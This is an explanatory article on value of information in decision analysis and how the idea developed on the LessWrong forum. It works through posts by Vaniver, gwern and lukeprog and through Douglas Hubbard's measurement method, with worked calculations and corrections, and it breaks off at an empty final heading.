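# "Value of information" on LessWrong: the posts, the tag and Douglas Hubbard's influence

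## What value of information means, and LessWrong before November 2011

Value of information (VOI) is a concept from decision analysis, the applied study of how to choose under uncertainty. It measures how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. It can help a firm decide whether a market survey is worth the fee, or a household decide whether to pay for a structural report on a house.

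LessWrong, which opened in 2009, is an online forum about rationality, in the sense of forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions. Its members write essays, vote on them and argue in the comments, often using terms from probability theory. The site has topic pages, called tags, each with a short definition and a list of posts that users have assigned to it. The *Value of Information* tag defines the concept as "how much answering a question allows a decision-maker to improve its decision".

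As a formula:

VOI = (expected value of the best choice made after learning) − (expected value of the best choice made now)

An expected value is an average over the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Nobody knows in advance which answer will come, so one calculates the first term by finding the best choice for each possible answer, then averaging the values of those choices, weighted by how likely each answer is.

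Suppose a used bicycle costs $200. It is worth $300 to a buyer if the frame is sound and nothing if the frame has a hidden crack, and the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance of a crack. Buying gains $100 with probability 0.8 and loses $200 with probability 0.2, for an average gain of $40. Buying is therefore the default choice, which is what the buyer would do without learning more. A buyer who could find out for certain whether the frame was cracked would buy only if it was sound, for an average gain of 0.8 × $100 = $80. This information is therefore worth $80 − $40 = $40.

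Now suppose a workshop will mend any crack for $60. Buying a cracked bicycle still leaves a gain of $40, so the buyer buys it whatever the answer is. The average gain is $88 with or without the answer. The buyer is as unsure as before, and a crack still reduces the gain by $60, but the answer is worth nothing because it wouldn't change the choice.

### Perfect and imperfect information

The $40 in the first version of the example is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the VOI of learning the true answer for certain. No inquiry into the question can be worth more than that, so EVPI is a quick way to rule out inquiries that cost too much. For example, a $50 inspection of this frame cannot pay for itself, however good the inspector.

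Most real evidence is imperfect. It moves the buyer from a prior, the probability before seeing the evidence, to a posterior, the probability afterwards, but leaves some uncertainty. For example, a mechanic might detect three out of four cracks and never raise a false alarm. The buyer walks away if the mechanic reports a crack. Otherwise the chance of a crack falls to about 6%, and the buyer buys. The average gain is 0.80 × $100 − 0.05 × $200 = $70, so this mechanic's opinion is worth $30.

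A second mechanic is right only 60% of the time, whether the frame is sound or cracked. A warning from this mechanic raises the chance of a crack from 20% to about 27%. Buying is worthwhile until that chance passes one in three, so the buyer would buy anyway. The opinion is therefore worth nothing to the buyer, even though it is evidence about the frame.

### Howard, Good and the theorem about free information

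*The Value of Information in War*, an article from ProbabilityManagement.org, credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with inventing "Information Value Theory" in 1966, and the consultant and author Douglas Hubbard, among others, with popularising it. In his 1966 paper, Howard uses the example of a construction company preparing a sealed bid for a contract, and works out how much it should pay a spy to reveal the lowest competing bid.

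The central idea is older, so "inventing" is too strong a word. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces it to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed that a bettor with more information can expect to gain at least as much as one with less. Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer wrote about the value of sample information in 1961.

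Philosophers usually cite the proof that the statistician I. J. Good gave in a three-page note in 1967. A decade earlier, A. J. Ayer had asked why a bettor should prefer an estimate of a horse's chance of winning based on a lot of evidence to one based on a little, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence has an expected value at least as high as acting on less, provided that the extra evidence costs nothing.

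The proof is short. Call the available choices A₁, A₂ and so on, and the possible results of an observation E₁, E₂ and so on. Write P(E) for the probability of a result and EU(A | E) for the expected value of a choice given that result. Someone who chooses now must settle on one A for all the results, and the best they can get is

max over A of [ Σ P(E) · EU(A | E) ].

Someone who looks first can pick a different A for each result, and expects

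Σ P(E) · [ max over A of EU(A | E) ].

After every result, the second person could make the single choice that is best overall, and departs from it only where another choice does better. Each term of the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term of the first. As Schwarz puts it, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two sums are equal when some single choice is best, or tied for best, after every result, as with the mended bicycle and the weaker mechanic.

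Since the theorem is valid, any dispute has to be about its assumptions.

The first is that looking takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunities. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow stress that Good never advised anyone to observe everything before acting.

The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected value, updates by conditionalization, and is sure that it will update this way. Conditionalization means setting the new probability of a hypothesis to its old probability given the evidence. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that people have good reasons to be unsure how they will update, and that rationality can require someone who is unsure to turn down free and relevant evidence.

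The theorem also requires that observing not change the payoffs. The observation may change what the agent believes about the relevant events, but not the events themselves. This condition fails when, for instance, a blackmailer reacts to the victim's now knowing. Pruss (2026) finds a related gap when the theorem is extended from being told a fact to running an experiment. His argument compares running the experiment and learning the result with running it and not learning the result. If observation itself collapses a quantum state, the second option may be physically impossible.

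The least obvious assumption is that the agent can tell exactly which result came up. Ahmed and Salow's counterexample is an unmarked clock face with a single hand that can point in any of sixty directions. A person glancing at it can place the hand only to within one position either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. The glance therefore always favours the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. If this person is offered two 60-cent tickets, one that pays $1 if the number is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even, they sensibly buy neither without looking, but always buy the losing one after looking.

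The case depends on a contested claim in epistemology, that someone can have a piece of evidence without being able to tell that it is the evidence they have. Ahmed and Salow concede that the claim is open to dispute, but argue that "look before you leap" was supposed to be a platitude and so should not depend on whether the claim is true. The worry seems remote when the evidence is a printed test result or a survey figure.

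### How much an answer can be worth

Good's theorem gives the sign of VOI and says nothing about its size. For one common case the size has a simple formula. Take two options, and let the difference in value between them follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. So m is how far one option leads on present evidence, and s is how uncertain that lead is. Then

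EVPI = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve's area to the left of a point. The formula comes straight from the definition. A person who knows the true difference takes the leading option when it really is better and switches when it is not, so perfect information is worth the average size of the shortfall that switching avoids, counting zero whenever no switch is needed.

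When the options are tied, m is zero and EVPI is about 0.4s. When one leads by a standard deviation, EVPI drops to 0.083s. If s is $1,000, it is worth paying up to about $400 for a certain answer in the first case and $83 in the second.

LessWrong got these figures from comments on a November 2011 post by the user Vaniver. One commenter offered a rule of thumb that learning which of two options is better is worth at most one standard deviation, or half of one if the distribution is symmetric. Another objected that if the difference between the options is sure to lie between 10 and 20, the better option is already known and the information is worth nothing, whatever the standard deviation. The first replied that the rule was only meant as an upper limit. The second commenter then worked through the normal case and got 0.4 and 0.083. This was a correct rediscovery, since Schlaifer had published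 a closed-form solution to the same problem in 1959.

The objector's shortcut for the values in between, 0.4·s·e^(−2m/s) for a lead of m, is less reliable:

| Lead, in standard deviations | EVPI by the exact formula | EVPI by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399s | 0.400s |
| 0.5 | 0.198s | 0.147s |
| 1 | 0.083s | 0.054s |
| 2 | 0.0085s | 0.0073s |
| 3 | 0.0004s | 0.0010s |

It is about a third too low at one standard deviation and more than twice too high at three, because the true value eventually falls faster than an exponential.

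The first commenter asked how much the assumptions of symmetry and thin tails mattered. They affect the exact figures, but the ceiling of half a standard deviation holds for any distribution that has a standard deviation. EVPI is highest at a tie, where it equals half the average absolute deviation, because deviations above and below the mean must balance. The average absolute deviation is never larger than the standard deviation, so EVPI can't exceed half a standard deviation.

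For a given s, then, EVPI is highest at a tie. As the lead grows, EVPI falls at a rate per dollar equal to the probability that the leading option is really the worse one, because only then would the answer prompt a switch. But if two options are tied because they are known to be nearly identical, s is tiny and finding out which is better is hardly worth anything.

### LessWrong before November 2011

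The tag page lists only three posts from before November 2011. In the earliest, from August 2009, the user haig asked how to cope with information overload. That post drew little interest, while the other two scored much higher. Users can tag an old post years later, so being listed doesn't show that a post used the term.

The first of the two is "Break your habits: be more empirical", which the user Academian posted in October 2010. Academian is Andrew Critch, who later republished the essay on his own site and credits it there as his inspiration for the "Try Things" idea in the curriculum of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops. The essay describes an analytical woman called Alice, who always walks the most efficient route to work, dances only tango and salsa, and sees a film only if three of her five closest friends recommend it. Her friend Bob tells her that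 she thinks too much. Critch argues that she has too little data for the amount of analysis she does, and that she should gather more by occasionally taking a scenic route, trying an unfamiliar dish or going somewhere new on holiday. Most such trials will disappoint her, as she expects, but each takes one evening, and she can keep doing the few things she likes.

That last point is a good VOI argument, because an answer that guides many later choices is worth more than an answer that guides one. But the republished essay uses the term "expected information gain" and never mentions the value of information. It also slightly overstates the theory by claiming that information has positive expected utility for an ideal Bayesian agent. Good proved that free information has an expected utility of zero or more, and it is zero whenever no result would change Alice's usual route. Critch limits the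 advice to experiments that are not too costly, and warns impulsive readers that it probably pushes them in the wrong direction. He gives no method for telling which experiments are worth doing.

The second post, from March 2011, is mainly about costs. In *Costs and Benefits of Scholarship*, lukeprog (2011) asks when it is worth reading the literature on a problem before working on it. He had just spent about 40 hours finding, acquiring and reading or skimming 90% of the writing on machine ethics, then a small and recent field. Procrastination was easy to study because a single review article covered much of the science. The neuroscience of desire was harder because he found almost nothing through an encyclopedia, a search engine or a textbook index, and still faced a long slog through papers. The post lists six benefits of scholarship and five costs, including time, money and the risk that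 reading becomes a way of putting off work. It concludes that scholarship is often a bad idea and that the lists can help readers decide when to do it.

The term "value of information" does not appear in this post either, and only some of the benefits would count towards it. Finding out that someone has already written the article one was planning clearly counts, because it changes what one does next. In that case, lukeprog writes two paragraphs and a link instead. Being taken seriously by experts is a benefit of having read the literature, but it does not come from making a better choice about the original question. The post contains no calculation, and lukeprog leaves the weighing to the reader's judgment.

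A third post, Richard_Kennaway's (2011) *When is further research needed?*, came closer to the theory, though the tag page does not list it. In it he proved Good's theorem, apparently without knowing of Good, since he wrote in June 2011 that he had not seen the result anywhere and that it might or might not be standard. His example is a choice between two options, one leading to marriage with a princess, worth +U, and the other to a tiger, worth −U. With the odds at 51 to 49, choosing at once has an expected value of 0.02U. An observation that identifies the right option with 99% certainty raises this to 0.98U. He also gave a case where evidence is worthless. Someone 75% confident in the first option makes a weak observation that will move their confidence to either 80% or 60%, and they pick the first option either way.

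The 81 comments were mostly unfavorable. Several used blackmail as a counterexample to Richard_Kennaway's summary that more information is never a bad thing. Kaj_Sotala doubted that the result had much application to real people's decisions. Kennaway replied that the same was true of other theorems the forum admired, and that anyone planning to build a machine on Bayesian principles had to accept this one. Cyan made a more damaging objection, that a theorem with so many simplifying assumptions had no bearing on the question in the title. Kennaway had left out the cost of gathering data and the time it takes, and further research is needed only if its value exceeds them.

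## The first worked examples, 2011 and 2012

In the autumn of 2011, lukeprog published a list of posts he wanted to write but probably never would, with value of information (VOI) first. Vaniver, a graduate student in operations research (the mathematical study of how to run complex operations), offered to write that post and took about a month. "Value of Information: Four Examples" appeared on 22 November 2011, the same day as a post by Kaj_Sotala on using VOI as a quick mental habit. Vaniver's post has 137 points on GreaterWrong (2011), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, more than any other post from the days around it.

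### The gum and the coin

Vaniver's first example is a bet. A friend sticks gum to one face of a quarter and charges $12 to play a game that pays $24 if the coin lands gum side down. If p is the chance of that happening, the expected profit is $24p − $12, which is positive only when p is above one half.

Nobody knows what the gum does to the coin. Vaniver starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average p is then one half and the bet is worth nothing either way. Now the friend offers to flip the coin once, with no money riding on it, before the player decides. If it lands gum down, high values of p become more likely, the average rises to 2/3, and playing is worth $24 × 2/3 − $12 = $4. If it lands gum up, the average falls to 1/3, playing would lose $4, and the player declines. Each result has a probability of one half, so

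VOI of one flip = ½ × $4 + ½ × $0 = $2.

A player who could learn p exactly would play only if it were above one half. The average profit would be $3, counting $24p − $12 when they play and zero when they don't. One flip is therefore worth two thirds as much as knowing p. If the player knows that the coin always lands the same way but not which way, one flip reveals which. That flip is worth $6, because there is an even chance it shows that playing will earn $12.

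Vaniver takes the $6 case to show that priors with separate clusters tend to have higher VOI than smooth ones, but the VOI depends on how spread out the prior is. For any prior with an average of one half, one flip of this coin is worth $24 times the variance of p. The variance is 1/12 for the uniform prior and 1/4 for the coin that always lands one way, which gives the $2 and the $6. With two clusters at 0.45 and 0.55, the flip would be worth only 6 cents. It would also be worth only a few cents under almost any prior on which a bit of gum hardly matters. For example, if p is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, with no value favored, the flip is worth 8 cents. The $2 therefore depends heavily on the uniform prior, which Vaniver admitted there were many reasons to be uncomfortable with.

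A second trial flip adds no value beyond the first, because it either confirms the first result or cancels it, and if the results cancel, the bet is worth zero whether or not the player takes it. A third flip adds 40 cents.

In the comments, one reader told Vaniver that the break-even chance should be one third. It is one half under the terms in the post, though one third would be right if the friend also returned the $12 stake. Another reader described two slot machines with unknown payout rates. A player with a uniform prior over each rate expects to win half the time, but may learn that the true rates are 0.1 and 0.2. The reader asked whether that information has negative value, since the player now expects to win less often. Vaniver replied that VOI is an average over every possible answer, calculated before the answer is known. Before learning the rates, the player should expect the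 better machine to pay out two thirds of the time on average, so knowing both rates is worth an extra sixth of a payout per play.

### California, a tick and a career

The second example comes from research by Kleinmuntz and Willis for the US Department of Homeland Security. California has hundreds of critical infrastructure sites, too many to assess each one's vulnerability to terrorism in detail. Kleinmuntz and Willis asked experts for quick ratings of how likely each site was to be attacked, how likely an attack was to succeed, and how many deaths and how much economic damage would follow. The experts rated economic damage on a logarithmic scale, where a 3 meant $100 million to $1 billion. Those ranges and the disagreements between experts supplied a prior for each site. Data on the cost and effectiveness of protective measures came from other sources.

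At $6 million per life, the worst consequence in the survey came to $6 billion, but the highest VOI for a detailed assessment of any site was $1.1 million. For many sites, the quick ratings already made it obvious whether protection was worth buying, so a detailed assessment would only have confirmed the choice.

Vaniver wrote that the value of learning more about the remaining sites was "necessarily small" because they were borderline. This is a mistake, since for a given uncertainty EVPI is highest when the options are tied. The options in the coin bet are tied, and knowing p is worth a quarter of the stake. If assessing a borderline site was worth little, it must be because the experts' ratings had left little uncertainty about how much protecting it would gain or lose.

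Kleinmuntz and Willis then considered a rule under which no site could receive protection without a detailed assessment. The highest value rose to $840 million. As Vaniver points out, most of this is the value of protection. The rule removes the option of protecting a site immediately, so the figure is not really a VOI. Suppose protecting a port would gain $500 million whatever the assessors found. Their findings would be worth nothing, but under the rule their report would be worth $500 million because the port could not be protected without it. Vaniver concluded that it can be costly to demand formal proof when good evidence is already available. He qualified this in a footnote because formal proof is harder to game, and suggested detailed checks on some randomly chosen sites to keep the experts honest.

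A discussion in the comments shows how easily the two values get mixed up. A reader asked where VOI appears in a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that is solved by working backwards from the results. Vaniver answered that one adds a choice about whether to run the test and compares its two branches. Another reader objected that the branches might differ in more than information, and proposed keeping the tree fixed and comparing the best plan that can depend on the result of a chance event with the best plan that cannot. That definition correctly gives the port assessment a value of zero.

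Vaniver's third example is a tick that he had found on his arm about two years earlier. He removed it before looking up the proper way to do so. Some ticks carry Lyme disease, and he was surprised to find a recommendation against testing people who had no symptoms after 30 days. The reason is false positives. Suppose one such person in 200 has the disease, and the test detects every case but wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. Four out of five positive results would then be false. If treatment isn't worthwhile at those odds, the test cannot change what the patient does and its VOI is zero. Waiting to see whether symptoms appeared cost nothing and could change the decision, since a blood test becomes useful once there is a rash or fever to explain. Vaniver argues that peace of mind is a separate benefit, and that it may be negative after subtracting the distress of false alarms. A commenter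 whose partner worked in a hospital reported that staff there also avoided tests that wouldn't change treatment. They had not tested an elderly woman with classic signs of cancer, because another condition would have taken priority in her treatment anyway.

lukeprog suggested the fourth example, choosing a career, which Vaniver found the hardest. There are hundreds or thousands of careers, and no obvious way to weigh pay, stress, status, satisfaction and the risk of unemployment against each other. Vaniver recommends screening first, perhaps with an aptitude test, which might cut the list to between six and twenty. Giving each remaining career a rough score then shows which facts could still change the choice. For example, someone who faints at the sight of blood doesn't need to know what surgeons earn. Vaniver gives no VOI figure for this example or the tick example.

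Vaniver explained in a comment that decision analysis usually assumes a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased. Choosing a career is more of a search problem, because listing the options is probably harder than picking one, and people can't predict what their research will turn up before they start. The calculation therefore suits people who have finished their background reading and are considering a further test. The term "small world" puzzled some readers, and Vaniver passed on an explanation from Ken Binmore's book *Rational Decisions*. In a small world, people can consider every possibility before acting, while in a large world they can't consider some possibilities until they arise. Chess is a small world, despite its vast number of positions, because the rules determine all of them in advance. People who believed that the earth was flat could hardly have assigned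 a probability to every other possible shape. Vaniver thought they would do better to keep some probability for "not flat" and fill in the details when evidence arrived.

This is a serious restriction, since many of the decisions people agonize over are of the second kind. VOI still has some use for them, because a person can ask whether any likely answer would change the plan, but the dollar figure is only as reliable as the list of options used to calculate it.

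### The request for more

Vaniver ended his first comment by asking whether readers wanted more practical decision analysis, which he found easier to care about than Sleeping Beauty, a much-debated probability puzzle. Several said yes. One thought LessWrong should have covered the subject years earlier, and another had tried to learn it but found nothing useful, perhaps because they didn't know the right search terms.

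Vaniver kept his word within a month. By 21 December 2011, GreaterWrong's date for the summary post, he had written a sequence on treating uncertainty as probability, the axioms of decision-making, how to reduce a messy situation to something calculable, and attitudes to risk, with the VOI post as its last part. The summary post, which scored 42 points, called the sequence a quicker and less complete version of a semester's course. The comparison horrified one reader, who had finished the sequence in about two hours. Vaniver replied that his own course had also included full case studies, many smaller exercises and practice at drawing estimates out of people, and that the practice examples were probably the most valuable part he had left out. He could not publish the real cases he had access to, and asked readers for problems to analyze. Readers who wanted practical decision analysis therefore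 got a clear account of the principles but few new calculations to learn from.

### gwern's eight experiments

The next set of calculations came from gwern, a writer who publishes experiments on himself on his website. He posted "Value of Information: 8 examples" on 18 May 2012, after the user ciphergoth asked what self-experimentation was worth. He wrote that it took him all afternoon because he turned out not to understand how to do the calculation, and he invited readers to check it.

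His method starts with the money that an answer would save each year. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 1.05 converts this into a present value, on the assumption that the saving lasts forever and that money a year away is worth about 5% less than money now. In effect it multiplies the yearly saving by 20.5. gwern then multiplies by a probability and by a rough score for the quality of the experiment:

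VOI = (yearly saving ÷ ln 1.05) × information quality × probability

Melatonin, a hormone people take to help them sleep, cost him $10 a year. He already took it, so only proof that it didn't work would change what he did. The savings from stopping would have a present value of $205. He cut this by a tenth, to $184, because his experiment was imperfect, then multiplied by the 20% chance that melatonin didn't work to get $36.80. At a minimum wage of $7 an hour, that justified about five hours of work, but he had spent ten to fifteen.

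He put figures on five of the eight experiments:

| Experiment | At stake each year | Probability used | Information quality | gwern's VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melatonin | $10 | 20% that it does not work | 90% | $36.80 |
| Vitamin D in the evening | $7.30 | 50% that it harms sleep | 90% | $67.30 |
| Adderall | $200 | 50% that it is useful | 25% | $512 |
| Low-dose lithium | $10 | 40% that it has a large effect | 75% | $61.40 |
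| Meditation | $427 | 60% that it reduces the need for sleep | 60% | $3,150 |

Adderall is a prescription amphetamine, and the $200 is the price of fifty pills. The meditation figure comes from a theory that every two minutes of meditation save one minute of sleep. If the theory is false, a half-hour session takes 15 minutes more of gwern's day than he hoped, or 61 hours a year if he meditates two days out of three. The experiment might waste $315 of his time, far less than its calculated value. He concluded that habits that take a lot of money or time deserve extensive testing.

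He estimated the VOI of the other three experiments at little or nothing. He expected to keep taking vitamin D in the morning and using a program that reddens his screen at night, almost regardless of the results. He rarely took modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, during the day, and he expected a trial to confirm that it did little for him. He ran all three experiments anyway, out of interest and to have something to tell people. VOI measures only the benefit of better decisions, so a low VOI doesn't mean that running them was a mistake.

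The table contains an error that the commenters seem to have missed. For melatonin, gwern multiplies the saving by the probability of the result that would produce it, but for lithium and meditation he uses the probability of the opposite result. He saves the $10 if lithium does not work, which on his figures has a probability of 60%, and he wastes the extra time meditating if the theory is false, which has a probability of 40%. By his own method, the lithium experiment should be worth $92 and the meditation experiment $2,100. The Adderall figure is unaffected only because both probabilities are 50%.

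### The corrections

gwern asked Vaniver to look the calculations over. Vaniver's smallest correction was to the terminology. Perfect information about melatonin was worth $41, because the $205 saving had only a 20% chance of arising. The $205 was the value of a perfect negative result.

His second correction undermined the melatonin calculation altogether. He replaced the quality score with a decision tree, and assumed that the experiment would give the right answer 95% of the time whether or not melatonin worked. A positive result would raise gwern's confidence from 80% to 99%. After a negative result it would be

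(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%.

Vaniver thought melatonin was probably worth taking even at 17%, because it was so cheap for what it offered. If so, neither result of the experiment would change what gwern did, and the experiment would be worth nothing.

gwern's own figures bear this out. He credited melatonin with trimming his sleep by 50 minutes a night, which is worth about $2,100 a year at $7 an hour. A 17% chance of that is worth about $370 a year, against $10 for the pills. A second negative result would cut the chance to about 1%, which is still worth more than $20. gwern admitted that he had assumed, without noticing, that he would stop after one negative result, and promised to reword the section. The calculation leaves out side effects, and a commenter observed that if melatonin were harmful, stopping would save far more than the price of the pills.

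Much later, another commenter recalculated the 17% and got 46%, by assuming that the experiment would miss a real effect 20% of the time (a power of 80%, which is a common standard in research) rather than Vaniver's 5%. Both calculations are correct on their assumptions, but the commenter's is closer to the experiment gwern ran. gwern had fewer than 50 usable pairs of nights, and worked out that he would have needed 53 for an 85% chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured. On the commenter's figure, melatonin would still have had a nearly even chance of working after a negative result, so gwern would have had even less reason to stop taking it.

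The last correction concerned the default choice. gwern already took melatonin, so information could help him only if it led him to stop. He did not take Adderall, so a trial could help only if it led him to start, and its value depended on how much good the drug would do. Vaniver called the lifetime benefit X. Not trying Adderall is worth $0, a failed trial costs $40 for ten pills, and a successful one is worth X minus the $40 and another $4,099 for a lifetime's supply. With even odds, the trial is worth half of (X − $4,179), which is about $2,900 if X is $10,000 and negative if X is $4,000. gwern's formula omits X, so it gives $512 in both cases. Another reader had asked whether he was leaving out the benefits of things that worked. He replied that he wouldn't be taking something unless he already expected it to be worthwhile, which is a fair answer for melatonin but not for Adderall.

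### Why 99% reliable is not 99% as valuable

Gwern based the quality score on the rule, stated at the start of his post, that 99% reliable information is worth 99% as much as perfect information. A coin toss answers any yes-or-no question correctly half the time, so under this rule it would be worth half of EVPI, but it is worth nothing.

The used bicycle from the previous section shows how the value really behaves. Perfect information about the frame was worth $40. An inspector who is right with probability q, whether the frame is sound or cracked, is worth $120q − $80, or nothing if that is negative:

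| Inspector's reliability | Actual VOI | VOI by gwern's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| 99% | $38.80 | $39.60 |
| 90% | $28.00 | $36.00 |
| 75% | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| 60% | $0 | $24.00 |

The rule does little harm at 99% here, but it does more with melatonin. Stopping melatonin by mistake would cost gwern about $2,100 a year, and stopping correctly would save him $10. He should therefore ignore a negative result unless the experiment is right about 99.9% of the time, which means a 99% reliable experiment is worth nothing to him.

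Information does not always have diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this observation to a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. The gummed coin is a small example, since the third flip is worth more than the second. Whitmeyer finds that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the amount of information. They always diminish under one natural measure and almost never under another.

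### Other people's decisions and research topics

A commenter suggested that gwern should count the value of his results to his readers, about a dozen of whom had started taking melatonin because of his essay. gwern preferred to leave this value out, since fudging the numbers a little would let it justify practically any experiment. He added that multiplying every experiment's return by the same number of readers would not change which one was best. That holds for returns, but the ranking by profit can change because the costs stay the same. For gwern alone, an experiment that returns $100 and costs $10 is more profitable than one that returns $200 and costs $150. If ten readers each gain as much as he does, the second is much more profitable.

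gwern also saw a use for VOI in choosing research topics, which he had been thinking about partly because of some work for lukeprog. His example was the Doomsday argument, which reasons from our place in the order of all human births that humanity is unlikely to last very much longer. Suppose, he wrote, that perfect information settled the question and gave a 95% probability that humanity would end by the year 5000. He put the value of knowing this close to zero, because the argument does not identify what will end humanity and so gives nobody anything to prevent. Asteroids are the opposite case. A spacecraft can do something about an asteroid if people find it in time, so gwern thought it worth paying an oracle billions for perfect information about anything heading for Earth. A collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical event in physics that would destroy everything, was not worth studying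 at all, except to find out whether particle accelerators might cause one.

The comparison judges whole fields of study by whether an answer would change anything, and it needs no formula. But "close to zero" is too hasty an estimate for the Doomsday argument. A government convinced of it might spend more on looking for threats in general, or invest less in projects meant to last ten thousand years, without knowing what the threat was. Showing that an answer is worthless requires checking every decision it might affect, and gwern considered only the attempt to prevent one particular catastrophe.

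## Hubbard's How to Measure Anything reaches LessWrong, 2013

On 7 August 2013, Luke Muehlhauser introduced LessWrong's readers to the consultant Douglas Hubbard's method with a long summary of his book *How to Measure Anything*, posted under the same title (Muehlhauser, 2013). The book argues that firms can measure things they usually call intangible, such as public image or the risk of bankruptcy. Vaniver and gwern had each calculated what one more fact would be worth for a single decision, and Hubbard's method repeats this calculation for every uncertain quantity in a business plan. Muehlhauser posts as lukeprog, and his list of unwritten posts had prompted Vaniver's.

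### Applied Information Economics

Hubbard defines a measurement as "an observation that quantitatively reduces uncertainty". A measurement need not be precise, so even a survey of ten people counts. One commenter objected that some observations increase uncertainty. For example, someone who is 90% sure a coin landed heads, and then sees evidence nine times more likely if it landed tails, should end up only 50% sure. Observations reduce uncertainty only on average, and another reader quoted a passage showing that Hubbard knew this.

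His consulting method, Applied Information Economics (AIE), has five steps:

1. Define the decision and the variables that bear on it.
2. State what you know about each variable, as a range or a probability.
3. Calculate the VOI of one variable after another, until you find one worth measuring.
4. Measure it, and go back to step 3.
5. When no variable is worth the cost of measuring, decide and act.

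Hubbard illustrates the first step with the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which was considering seven IT security projects. Nobody there had defined "IT security", so he used questions to define it as the frequency and cost of particular events, such as virus attacks and break-ins. For the second step, the department's experts gave ranges. For instance, they were 90% confident that an agency-wide virus attack would affect between 25,000 and 65,000 people.

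Such ranges are often too narrow. In some studies, people's 90% intervals contained the truth only half the time. Hubbard therefore trains his clients in calibration, partly with an "equivalent bet". Suppose you give a 90% interval for the year in which Newton published the law of gravitation. To try to win $1,000, you can either bet that the true year is inside your interval or spin a dial that wins 90% of the time. If you prefer the dial, you think your interval has less than a 90% chance of containing the year, and should widen it. If you prefer to bet on the interval, you should narrow it. You keep adjusting until you have no preference.

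### The advertising campaign

Hubbard calculates VOI from losses. To find the expected opportunity loss (EOL) of a choice, he multiplies each possible loss from choosing wrongly by its probability and adds the results. Suppose an advertising campaign will gain $40 million if it works and lose $5 million if it fails, and has a 40% chance of failing. Approving it has an EOL of 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million. Rejecting it has an EOL of 0.6 × $40 million = $24 million. The firm should approve the campaign. Perfect information would remove the $2 million EOL of approving, so the EVPI is $2 million. Averaging gains gives the same answer, because the firm expects $22 million if it approves now and $24 million if it can first learn whether the campaign will work.

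Muehlhauser gave both EOLs but not the $2 million. He also described VOI as the difference in EOL before and after a measurement, and a commenter asked which option's EOL he meant. It has to be the EOL of whichever option looks best at the time, and the figure after the measurement has to be averaged over the possible results. The commenter imagined a $10 bet at even odds on a coin from one of two equally likely batches, one landing heads 60% of the time and the other 80%. A wrong bet leaves the bettor $20 worse off than a right one, so betting on heads has an EOL of $6. Learning the batch changes this to $8 or $4, which still averages $6. Heads is the best bet for either batch, so the information is worth nothing.

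In a more realistic version, a marketing expert is 90% confident that the campaign will sell between 100,000 and 1 million units. Each unit earns $25, so the campaign breaks even at 200,000 units. Muehlhauser put EVPI at about $337,000. The same commenter could not get this figure from the spreadsheet linked in the summary, and found a separate mistake in the spreadsheet. The figure comes from the second edition of the book, where Hubbard (2010) reads a factor of 15 off a chart and calculates 15/1000 × $25 × 900,000 = $337,500.

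The formula for a normal distribution gives slightly less. A 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 273,600 units. The mean of 550,000 is 1.28 standard deviations above break-even. EVPI is then about 13,000 units, or $325,000, and the factor should have been about 14.45.

The summary's method gives neither figure. It says to cut the distribution into thousands of slices, multiply the midpoint of each slice by its probability and add up the results, which gives 550,000, the average number of units sold. The book's method correctly multiplies each slice's probability by the loss at its midpoint, counting the loss as zero above break-even. For example, sales within 500 units of 150,000 have a probability of about 0.05% and would lose $1.25 million, so that slice adds about $630 to EVPI.

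The assumptions about the range affect EVPI more than the misread chart does. The normal curve gives the campaign a 2% chance of selling fewer than zero units. Hubbard points out that a flop can reduce existing sales, but if the firm counts those cases as zero, EVPI falls to $269,000. If every figure from 100,000 to 1 million is equally likely and no other figure is possible, EVPI is $139,000. If the expert is overconfident and the 90% interval is really a 50% interval, EVPI rises to about $1.25 million, even when sales cannot fall below zero.

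### How much to spend

Hubbard often aims to spend about 10% of EVPI on a measurement, and sometimes only 2% on very large projects. Early measurements tend to reveal a lot, and they change what further measurement is worth. For the campaign, 10% of EVPI is about $33,000.

He also argues that VOI rises quickly at first and then levels off, so that halving the uncertainty is worth a little more than half of EVPI. For the campaign, assuming that the measurement has normally distributed errors, the values are:

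| Reduction in the width of the 90% interval | VOI | Share of EVPI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,400 | 0.4% |
| 25% | $46,000 | 14% |
| 50% | $183,000 | 56% |
| 75% | $288,000 | 89% |
| 100% | $325,000 | 100% |

He is right about halving the interval, but the first small reductions are worth almost nothing. The campaign starts so far ahead of break-even that slightly better information would rarely lead anyone to cancel it. A $33,000 study pays for itself only if it narrows the interval by more than about a fifth.

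Small samples can often do better than that. In another of Hubbard's examples, a firm should invest in remote meetings if the median employee spends more than 7% of their time traveling to meetings that could be held remotely. The EVPI is $15,000, so Hubbard would spend about $1,500 on measurement. Suppose the firm samples ten employees and only one is below 7%. Someone who started with no opinion about what share of the staff was below 7% should now think there is about a 0.6% chance that the median is. The firm can stop measuring, even though it still doesn't know the median with any precision.

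### The measurement inversion

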